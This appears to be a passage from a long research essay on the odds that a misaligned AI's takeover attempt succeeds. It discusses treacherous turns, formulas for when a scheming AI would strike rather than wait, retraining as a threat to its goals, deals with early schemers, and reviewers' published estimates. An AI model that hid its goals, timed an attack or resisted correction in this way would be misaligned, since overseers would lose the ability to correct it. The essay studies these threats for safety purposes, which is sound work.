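Changing sides matters because it would undermine the strategy that worked for titotal and Smerdon, which was to trade pieces while ahead. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, so the player who is ahead can't simply trade everything off and wait. A real conflict would be closer to shogi wherever an AI could take over machines or recruit people. Cortés won largely with fighters who had been on the other side. Defections could also hurt the AI, if some of its copies or human helpers decided they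 were better off with the defenders.

Resigning is also less serious in chess, because the player can start another game. Kaufman thinks Nakamura resigned some of his games too early because he only wanted wins. A government that surrendered to an AI might never get another chance, so it would have good reason to fight on from positions that looked lost. But it might also surrender a winning position if the AI took hostages or convinced it that the position was hopeless. Inca armies far larger than Pizarro's held back while their emperor was his prisoner.

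The AI's starting handicap may also be far larger than a queen. titotal imagines that people discover a rogue AI early, while it still relies on them for electricity and servers, and that the world's armies unite against it. As he puts it, it is hard to outthink a missile heading for your server farm at 800 km/h. People could also try to shut the AI down before resorting to missiles, as they could stop Stockfish by closing the laptop. They would lose that option once the AI had copies on machines that nobody knew about, though they would still have most of the resources.

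## When the AI chooses the moment

A missile can stop a rogue AI only if people discover the AI while it still depends on a server farm they can find. A patient AI would try to avoid early discovery by behaving well until it was strong enough to win. People would then learn of the conflict at a moment the AI had chosen, as in the fourth premise of the argument for near-certain success.

This premise leads to a selection argument. If an AI attempts a takeover only when it expects to win, the attempts that happen should mostly succeed, even if an attempt at a random moment would usually fail. Carlsmith gives a brief version in a footnote to his 2021 report, writing that strategically sophisticated systems are less likely to make attempts that will probably fail.

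### The treacherous turn

The idea goes back to *Superintelligence*. In an excerpt published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines a period in which driverless trucks crash and military drones hit civilians because the AIs controlling them make errors. Smarter systems make fewer errors, so people conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. Researchers then test a promising general AI in an isolated environment. Its behaviour inspires more confidence as it becomes more intelligent, so they let it out. Once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation", which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. The researchers' evidence that the AI was safe all came from a time when good behaviour served its interests.

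Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly, because an AI could turn on people without having planned to. An AI that wants to make its sponsor happy may do so for years by giving good advice and earning money, until it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. If it has a decisive strategic advantage by then, nobody can stop it; otherwise, it has a reason to wait. The AI also doesn't have to care about its own survival, since it might accept being switched off if it expects its programmers to give the next AI a similar goal.

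*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an AI that tampers with its own reward signal. People would shut the AI down if they found out, so it would have to wait until it had a "workable" takeover plan. But a workable plan may be far from certain to succeed, and how good it has to be depends on what the AI risks by waiting.

### A rule for when to act

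A simple rule illustrates this, though no real AI need follow it. Let success be worth 1 to the AI and failure 0. Its chance of success today is p. If it waits, it has a chance q of still being able to act later, and its chance of success would then be s. It does better to act now if

p > q × s.

With q at 0.9 and s at 0.99, the AI waits until p passes 0.89, so any attempt it makes is likely to succeed. With q at 0.2 and the same s, it acts once p passes about 0.2, so its attempt may have about an 80% chance of failing. The AI can be equally intelligent and equally eager for power in both cases, and it accepts worse odds in the second only because it probably won't get another chance. The selection argument therefore supports a probability of success near one, given an attempt, only if waiting is safe.

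A real AI would face this choice repeatedly. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a forum post, predicts that it would compare how fast its chances improve with how fast training erodes its goals. Suppose each month of waiting closes 10% of the gap between the AI's current chance of success and certainty, but also carries a fixed risk of losing the opportunity for good. The table shows the chance of success at which waiting another month stops being worthwhile.

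| Monthly risk of losing the opportunity | Chance of success at which the AI acts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 20% | 29% |

For the AI to wait until its chance of success reaches 99%, the monthly risk has to be about a hundredth of the rate at which its prospects improve. An AI that goes from hopeless to unstoppable in a week could easily meet this condition, because little is likely to go wrong in a week. An AI that needs several years could meet it only if almost nothing threatened it in the meantime. So the selection argument is strongest if AI improves as suddenly as Bostrom thinks it might, and much weaker if Christiano is right that such a jump is unlikely.

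Even a small risk of shutdown adds up for an AI that cares about the distant future. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) considers an AI that earns a reward at every time step and values each step's reward at 99% of the one before. If people have a 1% chance of shutting it down at each step, cooperating is worth about 50 steps' reward to it. Seizing control is worth 99, minus whatever it loses in the fight. The AI therefore fights unless it would lose more than about 49 steps' reward by doing so.

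Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so we can't use his model to estimate how likely success is. But we can easily add a chance of failure. Suppose a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, and fighting causes it no other loss. With a 1% risk per step, the AI should fight whenever its chance of winning is above 51%, at least if it expects that chance to stay the same.

### What makes waiting dangerous

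AI companies regularly replace their best models, so an AI that waits may be replaced by a newer one. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes CoCo-Q, a fictional misaligned AI that wants to take over but knows that it is too weak and that its developer is about to build a stronger model. Under the simple rule, it should try anyway, because q is close to zero. CoCo-Q never does, because none of its opportunities seems worth the risk of getting caught. Its successor, also misaligned, eventually takes over. The rule fails here because it treats a failed attempt as no worse than never trying.

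Retraining is a threat even to an AI that stays in use, since it could change what the AI wants. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith doubts the theory that an AI can protect its goals by doing its training tasks as well as possible, so that training has no reason to alter anything but its skills. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in the desert for a million years in exchange for billions of dollars. If a machine adjusted the altruist's brain whenever he stacked well or badly, he would probably end up caring about bricks. Carlsmith also credits Katja Grace with the point that many different goals would lead an AI to behave equally well in training, so nothing stops one from drifting into another, and an AI that wants paperclips might come to want staples instead.

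Waiting is worth half as much to the AI if it would value a victory by its altered future self half as much as its own. With q at 0.9 and s at 0.99, it would then act once p passed 0.45 instead of 0.89. An AI that doesn't mind small changes in its goals could wait longer, but small changes can add up to a large one.

Rival AIs also give an AI a reason to act sooner. An AI that wants paperclips gains little if a different misaligned AI takes over first and fills the world with staples. If several such AIs are waiting, the one with the most to lose from delay may move first, even if it isn't the strongest. They could agree to act together, but Carlsmith points out that such a deal would usually reduce what each gets.

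Defences may also improve while the AI waits. Carlsmith expects developers to use earlier AIs to strengthen security and watch over the first superintelligence. This could lower q, because the AI might be caught, and also s. If the defenders are improving faster than the AI, its chances are best now, and it has no reason to wait even if waiting is perfectly safe. Saklakov argues that if an AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, and both sides know it, people have reason to shut it down first. That gives the AI another reason to act early.

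### When the AI misjudges its chances

The selection argument depends on the AI being both patient and right about its odds. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith explicitly assumes that an AI attempting a takeover has chosen rationally and judges its chances at least fairly well. Those assumptions are reasonable for studying the most worrying cases, but they leave out attempts that are mistakes.

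Choosing the moment can make mistakes more likely to matter, since an opportunity may look good only because the AI has misunderstood it. Suppose that 1% of an AI's opportunities offer a 95% chance of success and the rest offer 5%. The AI recognises every good opportunity, but it also mistakes one bad opportunity in a hundred for a good one. Because bad opportunities are far more common, about half of the opportunities that look good are bad. If the AI acts on the first one that looks good, it expects a 95% chance of success but has only about a 50% chance.

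A more intelligent AI would make fewer such errors, but it would never have practiced a takeover, so it could not learn from experience. Readers of *Can the AI afford to wait* disagreed about how serious this is. One guessed that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would already behave quite rationally. Another thought that such an AI might understand the world very well and still handle its own future goals badly, because training had not selected for that ability.

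### Long shots and bargains

An AI may also care about things other than winning. Carlsmith compares its best "rogue" option with its best peaceful one. He considers how much the AI wants the power it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be if it never tried. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She has an even chance of getting away with it, but would have to live on the run if she did.

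If keeping her job is worth N to her, a successful theft W and a failed one F, she should steal only if her chance of success is above

(N − F) / (W − F).

Suppose she values her job at 3, a successful theft at 10 and prison at −20. She then needs a 77% chance of success for the theft to be worth attempting. If she valued a successful theft at 1,000, a little over 2% would be enough.

An AI with enormous ambitions could be like the second employee. If it wants to control a galaxy, any peaceful alternative may seem almost worthless, and a small chance of victory could justify an attempt. But ambition alone doesn't make an AI hasty, because a later victory would be worth just as much to it. If it can wait safely for better odds, it will, and it will attempt a takeover with poor odds only if it expects no better opportunity.

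Carlsmith notes that a decisive strategic advantage makes the AI's decision much simpler. It no longer has to worry about failure, and it has so many ways to win that it can probably find one it doesn't object to. Even a slight preference for ruling the world is then enough for it to try. He thinks much of the classic writing on AI risk starts from this case and neglects the harder decision a weaker AI would face. Anyone who starts there has assumed that an attempt would likely succeed, rather than deriving this from the AI's willingness to wait for the right moment.

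People might persuade weaker AIs to forgo a takeover attempt by offering them something better. Redwood Research suggests paying an early misaligned AI through a foundation whose trustees would spend the money on anything harmless that the AI values. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and not try to take over the company. Even a very ambitious AI might accept if it had little chance of winning alone. The main difficulty is that the AI may not trust the offer, since it cannot sue a company that breaks its promise and may fear that people will use what it reveals against it. Redwood Research draws on Fearon's explanation of why states sometimes fight wars that a bargain could have prevented, and is tentatively optimistic that people could make credible promises.

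Powerful AIs would be much harder to persuade to accept a deal, so bargains could make the world safer while raising the chance that any takeover attempt that does occur succeeds. Suppose six misaligned AIs would each have a 10% chance of success and four would each have a 90% chance. If all ten would attempt a takeover, the average chance is 42%. If the six weak ones accept a deal, the average rises to 90%, but there would be four attempts instead of ten. The deals would also give people a warning without anyone having to survive an attack first.

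### Would early failures warn us?

If no deal reveals the problem, a failed takeover attempt might. How many such warnings people can expect depends partly on how large the gap in ability is between an AI that can do little harm and one that nobody can stop.

Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) that this range is narrow. He expects few AIs to be able to do a trillion dollars' worth of damage but not kill everyone, because better thinking can suddenly become useful. He could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds. An AI that is 90% of the way to understanding how its nanomachines would work cannot build machines that are 90% as effective. Carlsmith replied that new technologies often start out poor and improve steadily. The first aeroplanes flew only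 hundreds of feet, and it took time before they could cross the Atlantic. But he found Soares's view plausible enough to consider revising his own estimate.

Boaz Barak argues for a wide range in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He thinks AI will advance continuously, with many accidents before any system has the intelligence, misalignment and unmonitored power needed to kill everyone. People would therefore have more than one chance to get things right. A commenter on the essay objects that continuous progress doesn't remove the difference between a failure people can learn from and one that kills them. Both points seem right. People could learn a great deal from weak AIs and still not know whether the lessons applied to a much stronger one.

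AI may also cross a wide range of ability very quickly. If the range spans a tenfold increase and ability doubles every year, crossing it takes about 3.3 years. If ability doubles every month, it takes about 3.3 months, which is hardly enough time for governments to agree on a response.

Carlsmith suggests that an AI may learn that power is useful at about the same time as it learns to avoid getting caught. If so, there might be few open takeover attempts, or none, even during a long crossing. CoCo-Q, for example, never makes one. Warnings would then come mainly from AIs that misjudged their chances or could not wait, and these same AIs make the selection argument unreliable.

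People might also ignore the warnings they get. Soares calls COVID-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and predicts that it won't even lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that the pandemic caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths, yet society has done surprisingly little to prepare for another. Carlsmith responds that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were much smaller disasters but provoked a strong reaction against nuclear power. If an AI killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, he expects there would be research bans and even threats of war against countries that build large computing clusters. Soares agrees that such an event might change people's minds but thinks it very unlikely that an AI would do so much damage and then fail.

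In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that warnings are unlikely to be clear. They say there have already been plenty, such as when a version of OpenAI's o1 model tried to overwrite its successor's weights. Such incidents fall short of a takeover attempt, and people can easily dismiss each one as a fault to fix in the next version.

How people respond to a failed attempt matters more if there are many attempts. Ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, have a 65% chance of producing at least one success, so a low chance per attempt would be little comfort. If people learned enough from each failure to halve the next AI's chance, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would fall to 19%.

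## Published estimates and what they are estimates of

The 10% chance per attempt in that example was invented, but there are published estimates of how likely misaligned AI is to defeat humanity. Many of them concern the fifth premise of Carlsmith's 2021 report, which is that AI power-seeking that has already done over $1 trillion of damage will go on to permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters to review the report and give their own probabilities, which Carlsmith collected in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, and Carlsmith reports their final medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

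The third column of the table shows each person's figure for the fifth premise multiplied by their figure for the fourth, which is that misaligned AI does that much damage in the first place.

| Who | Fifth premise | Fourth and fifth together | What the review stresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95% | 86% | Useful warnings may never come, and people would respond badly |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 9% | Early warnings and corrections prevent most large failures |
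| Eli Lifland | 80% | 72% | Many different actors could each deploy a dangerous AI |
| David Wallace | 75% | 71% | Builders of such AI would probably understand its goals |
| Neel Nanda | 64% | 40% | Biases affect decisions to deploy AI |
| Ben Levinstein | 50% | 40% | Much depends on the balance between aligned and misaligned AIs |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 20% | People have a better chance of avoiding large failures |
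| Joseph Carlsmith | 40% | 26% | Recovery is possible, but the situation would be dire |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | It is unclear what disempowerment would look like |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 20% | 13% | Rival AIs and control of computing power keep an AI in check |
| Superforecasters (median) | 5% | 1% | Individual reasons vary |
| David Thorstad | 0.5% | 0.15% | Disempowerment is unlikely to be permanent |
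| Anonymous computer scientist | Far below 1% | Far below 1% | Human misuse of AI would provide early warnings |

Soares is missing from the table because he gave a single probability, 95%, that the last three premises are all true. His probability for the fifth premise, given the fourth, must therefore be at least 95%, so he is at least as pessimistic as Kokotajlo.

These views date from 2021 to 2023. Some of the same people have written about AI since, but none of the works below includes a new estimate of the fifth premise. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges mathematical results that supposedly show AIs will seek power at all.

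### Reasons for the high and low figures

Kokotajlo thinks people would handle the danger badly. He tested Carlsmith's total of 5% with a shorter calculation. Suppose there is at least a 10% chance that the relevant kind of AI exists by 2035, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it arrives that early. The risk by 2035 alone is then at least 5%, so the risk by 2070 must be higher. He chose 50% because an early arrival would leave little time for safety research or warnings, and would probably mean AI was improving quickly. Carlsmith did not accept the 50%.

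Timing matters for the low figures too. Aschenbrenner gave only a 25% chance that such AI would be possible and affordable by 2070, and Garfinkel gave 30%. They presumably imagined a world with decades to prepare, which looks less likely after the progress of the past few years.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage with little more than very good thinking, for instance by getting money anonymously online and hiring people to synthesise RNA without meeting them. Carlsmith replies that such stories rely heavily on nanotechnology, biotechnology and unlimited hacking. Without them, he finds it harder to explain how an AI would win through persuasion, business or conventional weapons. Soares thinks those technologies, together with direct hacking of human minds and undiscovered physics, are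 easily enough.

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, treats a misaligned AI as one dangerous power among many. His example is China, which he describes as a misaligned and probably power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. Its competitors keep it in check, and he expects the same to happen with AI. Defenders would have their own AIs, the US Navy could stop shipments of chips, and missiles could destroy data centres. He also finds it implausible that rival countries would put the same or very similar AIs in charge of their armies.

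Carlsmith answers that all these AIs could be misaligned for the same reason, namely that nobody had worked out how to align them. A trained AI might also do great harm with a small share of the world's computing power. And rivalry between AIs doesn't guarantee that people can compete with any of them. He imagines very powerful, evenly matched AIs that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They hold each other in check, but humans have no more say than chimpanzees have in the affairs of rival nations.

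Aschenbrenner concedes that "we are doomed" if somebody in a garage could suddenly build such an AI in a world like ours. So his 20% estimate is compatible with near-certain defeat by an AI that leaps far ahead of everyone else. It is low mainly because he doubts that an AI will make such a leap.

Garfinkel gives 30% but has doubts about the question. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he says he can recognise disempowerment if AIs kill or imprison everyone, but isn't sure which milder outcomes count. Disempowerment might happen in one disaster or gradually over many years. A trillion dollars of damage is also ambiguous, because it could mean a pandemic, a financial crash or just a wasteful policy, and some of these would require a much more frightening AI than others. He would rather skip the fourth premise and estimate disempowerment directly, so the table's third column is the better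 guide to his view.

The superforecasters' 5% estimate changed Carlsmith's view only somewhat. He found their written arguments mostly unpersuasive, and their record on questions about the distant future is less proven. Forecasters also have a poor record on AI progress, but they may well be better at the different task of judging whether people would recover from a disaster.

### From the fifth premise to the success conditional

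The table allows a rough correction for the attempts that people stop early, which the fifth premise leaves out. Suppose that Carlsmith's first three premises are true, and that disempowerment always begins with a takeover attempt and passes through the trillion-dollar stage. Then

P(success | attempt) = P(fourth and fifth premises) / P(attempt).

The probability of an attempt is at most 1 and, if all damage on that scale comes from attempts, at least the probability of the fourth premise. The success conditional must therefore lie between the two figures in a person's row. The range is 26% to 40% for Carlsmith. It is 9% to 90% for the anonymous software engineer, because this reviewer expects people to stop nearly all misaligned AIs early but to lose to most of those they don't stop.

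This gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds if at least one occurs. Both assumptions are doubtful. An AI might cause a crash while stealing money, without trying to rule anyone. Carlsmith, in his replies to Garfinkel, also raises the possibility that AIs might build an economy that outgrows human institutions without doing any damage. People would then lose control even though the fourth premise was false.

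The fifth premise also covers very different opponents. Carlsmith thinks disempowerment would most likely come either from a group of AIs with something like a decisive strategic advantage, or from misaligned AIs around the world gaining power in different ways within about five years. Under the third premise, aligned AI is much harder to build but may still exist, so a reviewer has to average over worlds with strong AI defenders and worlds with none.

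### How capable is the attacker?

The widest variation is in the ability of the AI. Carlsmith's systems could be slightly superhuman or could out-think all of humanity. Suppose a vastly superhuman AI succeeds in 99% of its attempts and a slightly superhuman one in 30%. If w is the share of attempts that come from the vastly superhuman kind, then

P(success | attempt) = 0.99w + 0.30(1 − w).

The result is about 65% if the two kinds of attempt are equally common, 37% if one attempt in ten is of the stronger kind, and 92% if nine in ten are.

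A w of about 14% therefore gives Carlsmith's 40%, 72% gives Lifland's 80%, and 94% gives Kokotajlo's 95%. People with these three estimates could agree about how each kind of AI would fare and disagree only about which kind would attack. Aschenbrenner's 20% doesn't fit, because the formula never gives less than 30%. He must also expect a slightly superhuman AI to do worse than it does in this example.

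The shares must be calculated from attempts, not from the number of AIs. If both kinds are equally common but the weaker kind usually waits for better odds and attacks a quarter as often, the stronger kind makes 80% of attempts (w = 80%) and the average rises to 85%.

The average also leaves out the order of events. The slightly superhuman AI would probably come first. If people would respond to a failed attempt by building the stronger AI, and it also attacked, the chance that one of the two succeeded would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.99, or over 99%. If a failed attempt would persuade everybody to stop, the chance would be 30%. Someone who expects humanity to lose in the end may therefore still think the first attacker has a fairly low chance of success.

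### Estimates with other conditions

Most of the numbers people quote about AI risk measure something other than the chance that a takeover attempt would succeed. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines p(doom) as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and warns that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. A p(doom) of 10% could come from someone who thinks an attempt is 10% likely and sure to succeed, or from someone who is sure there will be an attempt and gives it a 10% chance of success. Christiano's 2023 estimate of a 22% chance of AI takeover combines the same two probabilities. It also depends on how much people do to prevent a takeover, since he thought the chance would be at least 50% if nobody made any effort.

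Other estimates assume that the takeover has succeeded. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* offers the guess that about half of the people alive would then die, in expectation, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. These figures exclude cases where AIs gain power through trade with humans and largely keep their side of the deal. If a takeover attempt had a 65% chance of success, the chance that it succeeded and led to extinction would be 0.65 × 0.25, or about 16%.

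Recent statements about whether a takeover attempt would succeed tend not to include numbers. Amodei gives a hostile population of 50 million geniuses a "fairly good shot", and Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that a superintelligence would succeed.

Dung concludes in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He argues that people can build AI capable of doing this, that they will build it, that some of it will be misaligned, and that the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity. He has no separate premise about success, because an AI that can disempower humanity and tries to will presumably succeed. Anyone who doubts that takeover attempts would succeed therefore has to object to the first premise.

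In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates uses a numerical model that accounts for people's uncertainty about each step instead of giving each a single probability. He puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. Such a method can sound reassuring because most cases can look safe even when the average risk is high. Suppose a disaster needs two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The disaster's probability is then equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. It is below 10% in three of the four cases, but the average is 25%, and that is the probability someone should use if they can't tell which case is real.

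The choice of average matters for the fifth premise as well. Eleven individuals in the table gave an exact figure. The arithmetic mean of their figures is 54%, and the geometric mean (the eleventh root of their product) is 35%. Without Thorstad's estimate, the arithmetic mean is 59% and the geometric mean is 54%. With the geometric mean, one very low estimate can therefore change whether the group appears to think humanity would probably lose.

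EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* comes closer to modelling the contest itself, because it describes competition between cooperative and uncooperative AIs. Dan Hendrycks has argued that the uncooperative ones would probably spread faster, but EleutherAI's central estimate gives neither side an advantage, with a wide range in both directions. If uncooperative AIs start as 1% of the total and their number relative to the cooperative ones grows by 5% a month, they become the majority in just under eight years. If that ratio shrinks by 5% a month, they almost disappear. A model can calculate the consequences of such an advantage, but it can't establish whether the advantage exists.

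### The multi-stage fallacy

Critics of Carlsmith's method say that dividing a conclusion into many steps and multiplying their probabilities can make the conclusion seem less likely than it is. Yudkowsky named this the "multiple-stage fallacy". Carlsmith acknowledges the biases behind it, including the difficulty of imagining that all the earlier steps have already happened.

That difficulty is especially serious for the fifth premise. Suppose there is an even chance that the world handles AI competently or incompetently, and that it faces three tests. A competent world fails each test with probability 10%, and an incompetent one with probability 90%. Before any tests, each failure has a probability of 50%, so someone who ignored the connection would put the chance of three failures at 0.5³, or 12.5%. The correct figure is

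(0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2 = 36.5%.

If the world fails the first test, it is probably the incompetent kind, so the chance of failing the second is 82%. After two failures, the chance of a third is 89%.

The fifth premise applies only after people have built and deployed misaligned AI and let it do enormous damage. A forecaster who gives the premise 5% has to believe that such a world would recover 95% of the time. This could be right, because disasters can provoke a strong response, but it takes more optimism than believing the same about today's world.

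As the critics predict, several sets of estimates multiply to less than the overall figure the forecasters gave or expected. The superforecasters' medians multiply to a 0.2% risk of existential catastrophe by 2070, but when asked directly they said 1%. Garfinkel's figures multiply to 0.4%, and he wrote in a comment on the collected reviews that he had expected something closer to a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, while his overall estimate was 65%.

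If someone's direct guess doesn't match the estimate they get by combining premises, their numbers are inconsistent, but the mismatch doesn't show which number is wrong. The direct guess could be too high, perhaps because a vivid story of AI takeover makes people forget how many things have to happen first. Carlsmith points out that using fewer premises can hide how many conditions a conclusion depends on, and that some conclusions really do depend on many.

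Reluctance to give extreme answers can distort the product of many probabilities. One reader of the reviews noted that adding ten premises, each given only 99% out of modesty, would lower the final probability by about a tenth even if all ten were obviously true. The effect on a single estimate, such as the one for the fifth premise, is less predictable, because modesty may keep a pessimist from saying 99.9% or an optimist from saying 0.1%.

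### What has to go right for humanity?

Lifland and Soares also object that Carlsmith's argument lists the things that must all go wrong for humanity to lose, when they would rather list the things that must all go right for it to survive. Lifland compares this to strategy board games, where players aim for "win conditions", positions from which they can be confident of winning. For humanity, this would be a state in which nobody is going to release an AI that could take over, since avoiding disaster with one AI is not enough if somebody else can build another the following year.

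The overall risk depends heavily on the number of actors. If twenty companies and governments each have an independent 5% chance of releasing an AI that disempowers humanity, the chance that none of them does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Someone who considered only one of them would estimate a 95% chance of safety.

Carlsmith agreed that humanity needs to reach a state where no one deploys such an AI, but thought that asking about good futures in general would make the question too broad, because it would bring in human misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that these were outside the report's scope, but replied that it would still help to know which situations are stable enough to prevent a catastrophe, even if they are far from ideal.

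Listing what must go right can also mislead, because people may need only one of their safeguards to work. If five independent safeguards each have a 30% chance of working and one is enough, the chance of survival is about 83%. A pessimist who treated all five as necessary would put it at about 0.2%.

The objection applies mainly to the total risk over many years, during which humanity may have to survive every attempt. The success conditional is about a single attempt, in which many things may also have to go right for the AI, from hiding its preparations to keeping its computers running. Lifland's twenty actors could make an attempt harder if some of them have AIs that would help stop it.
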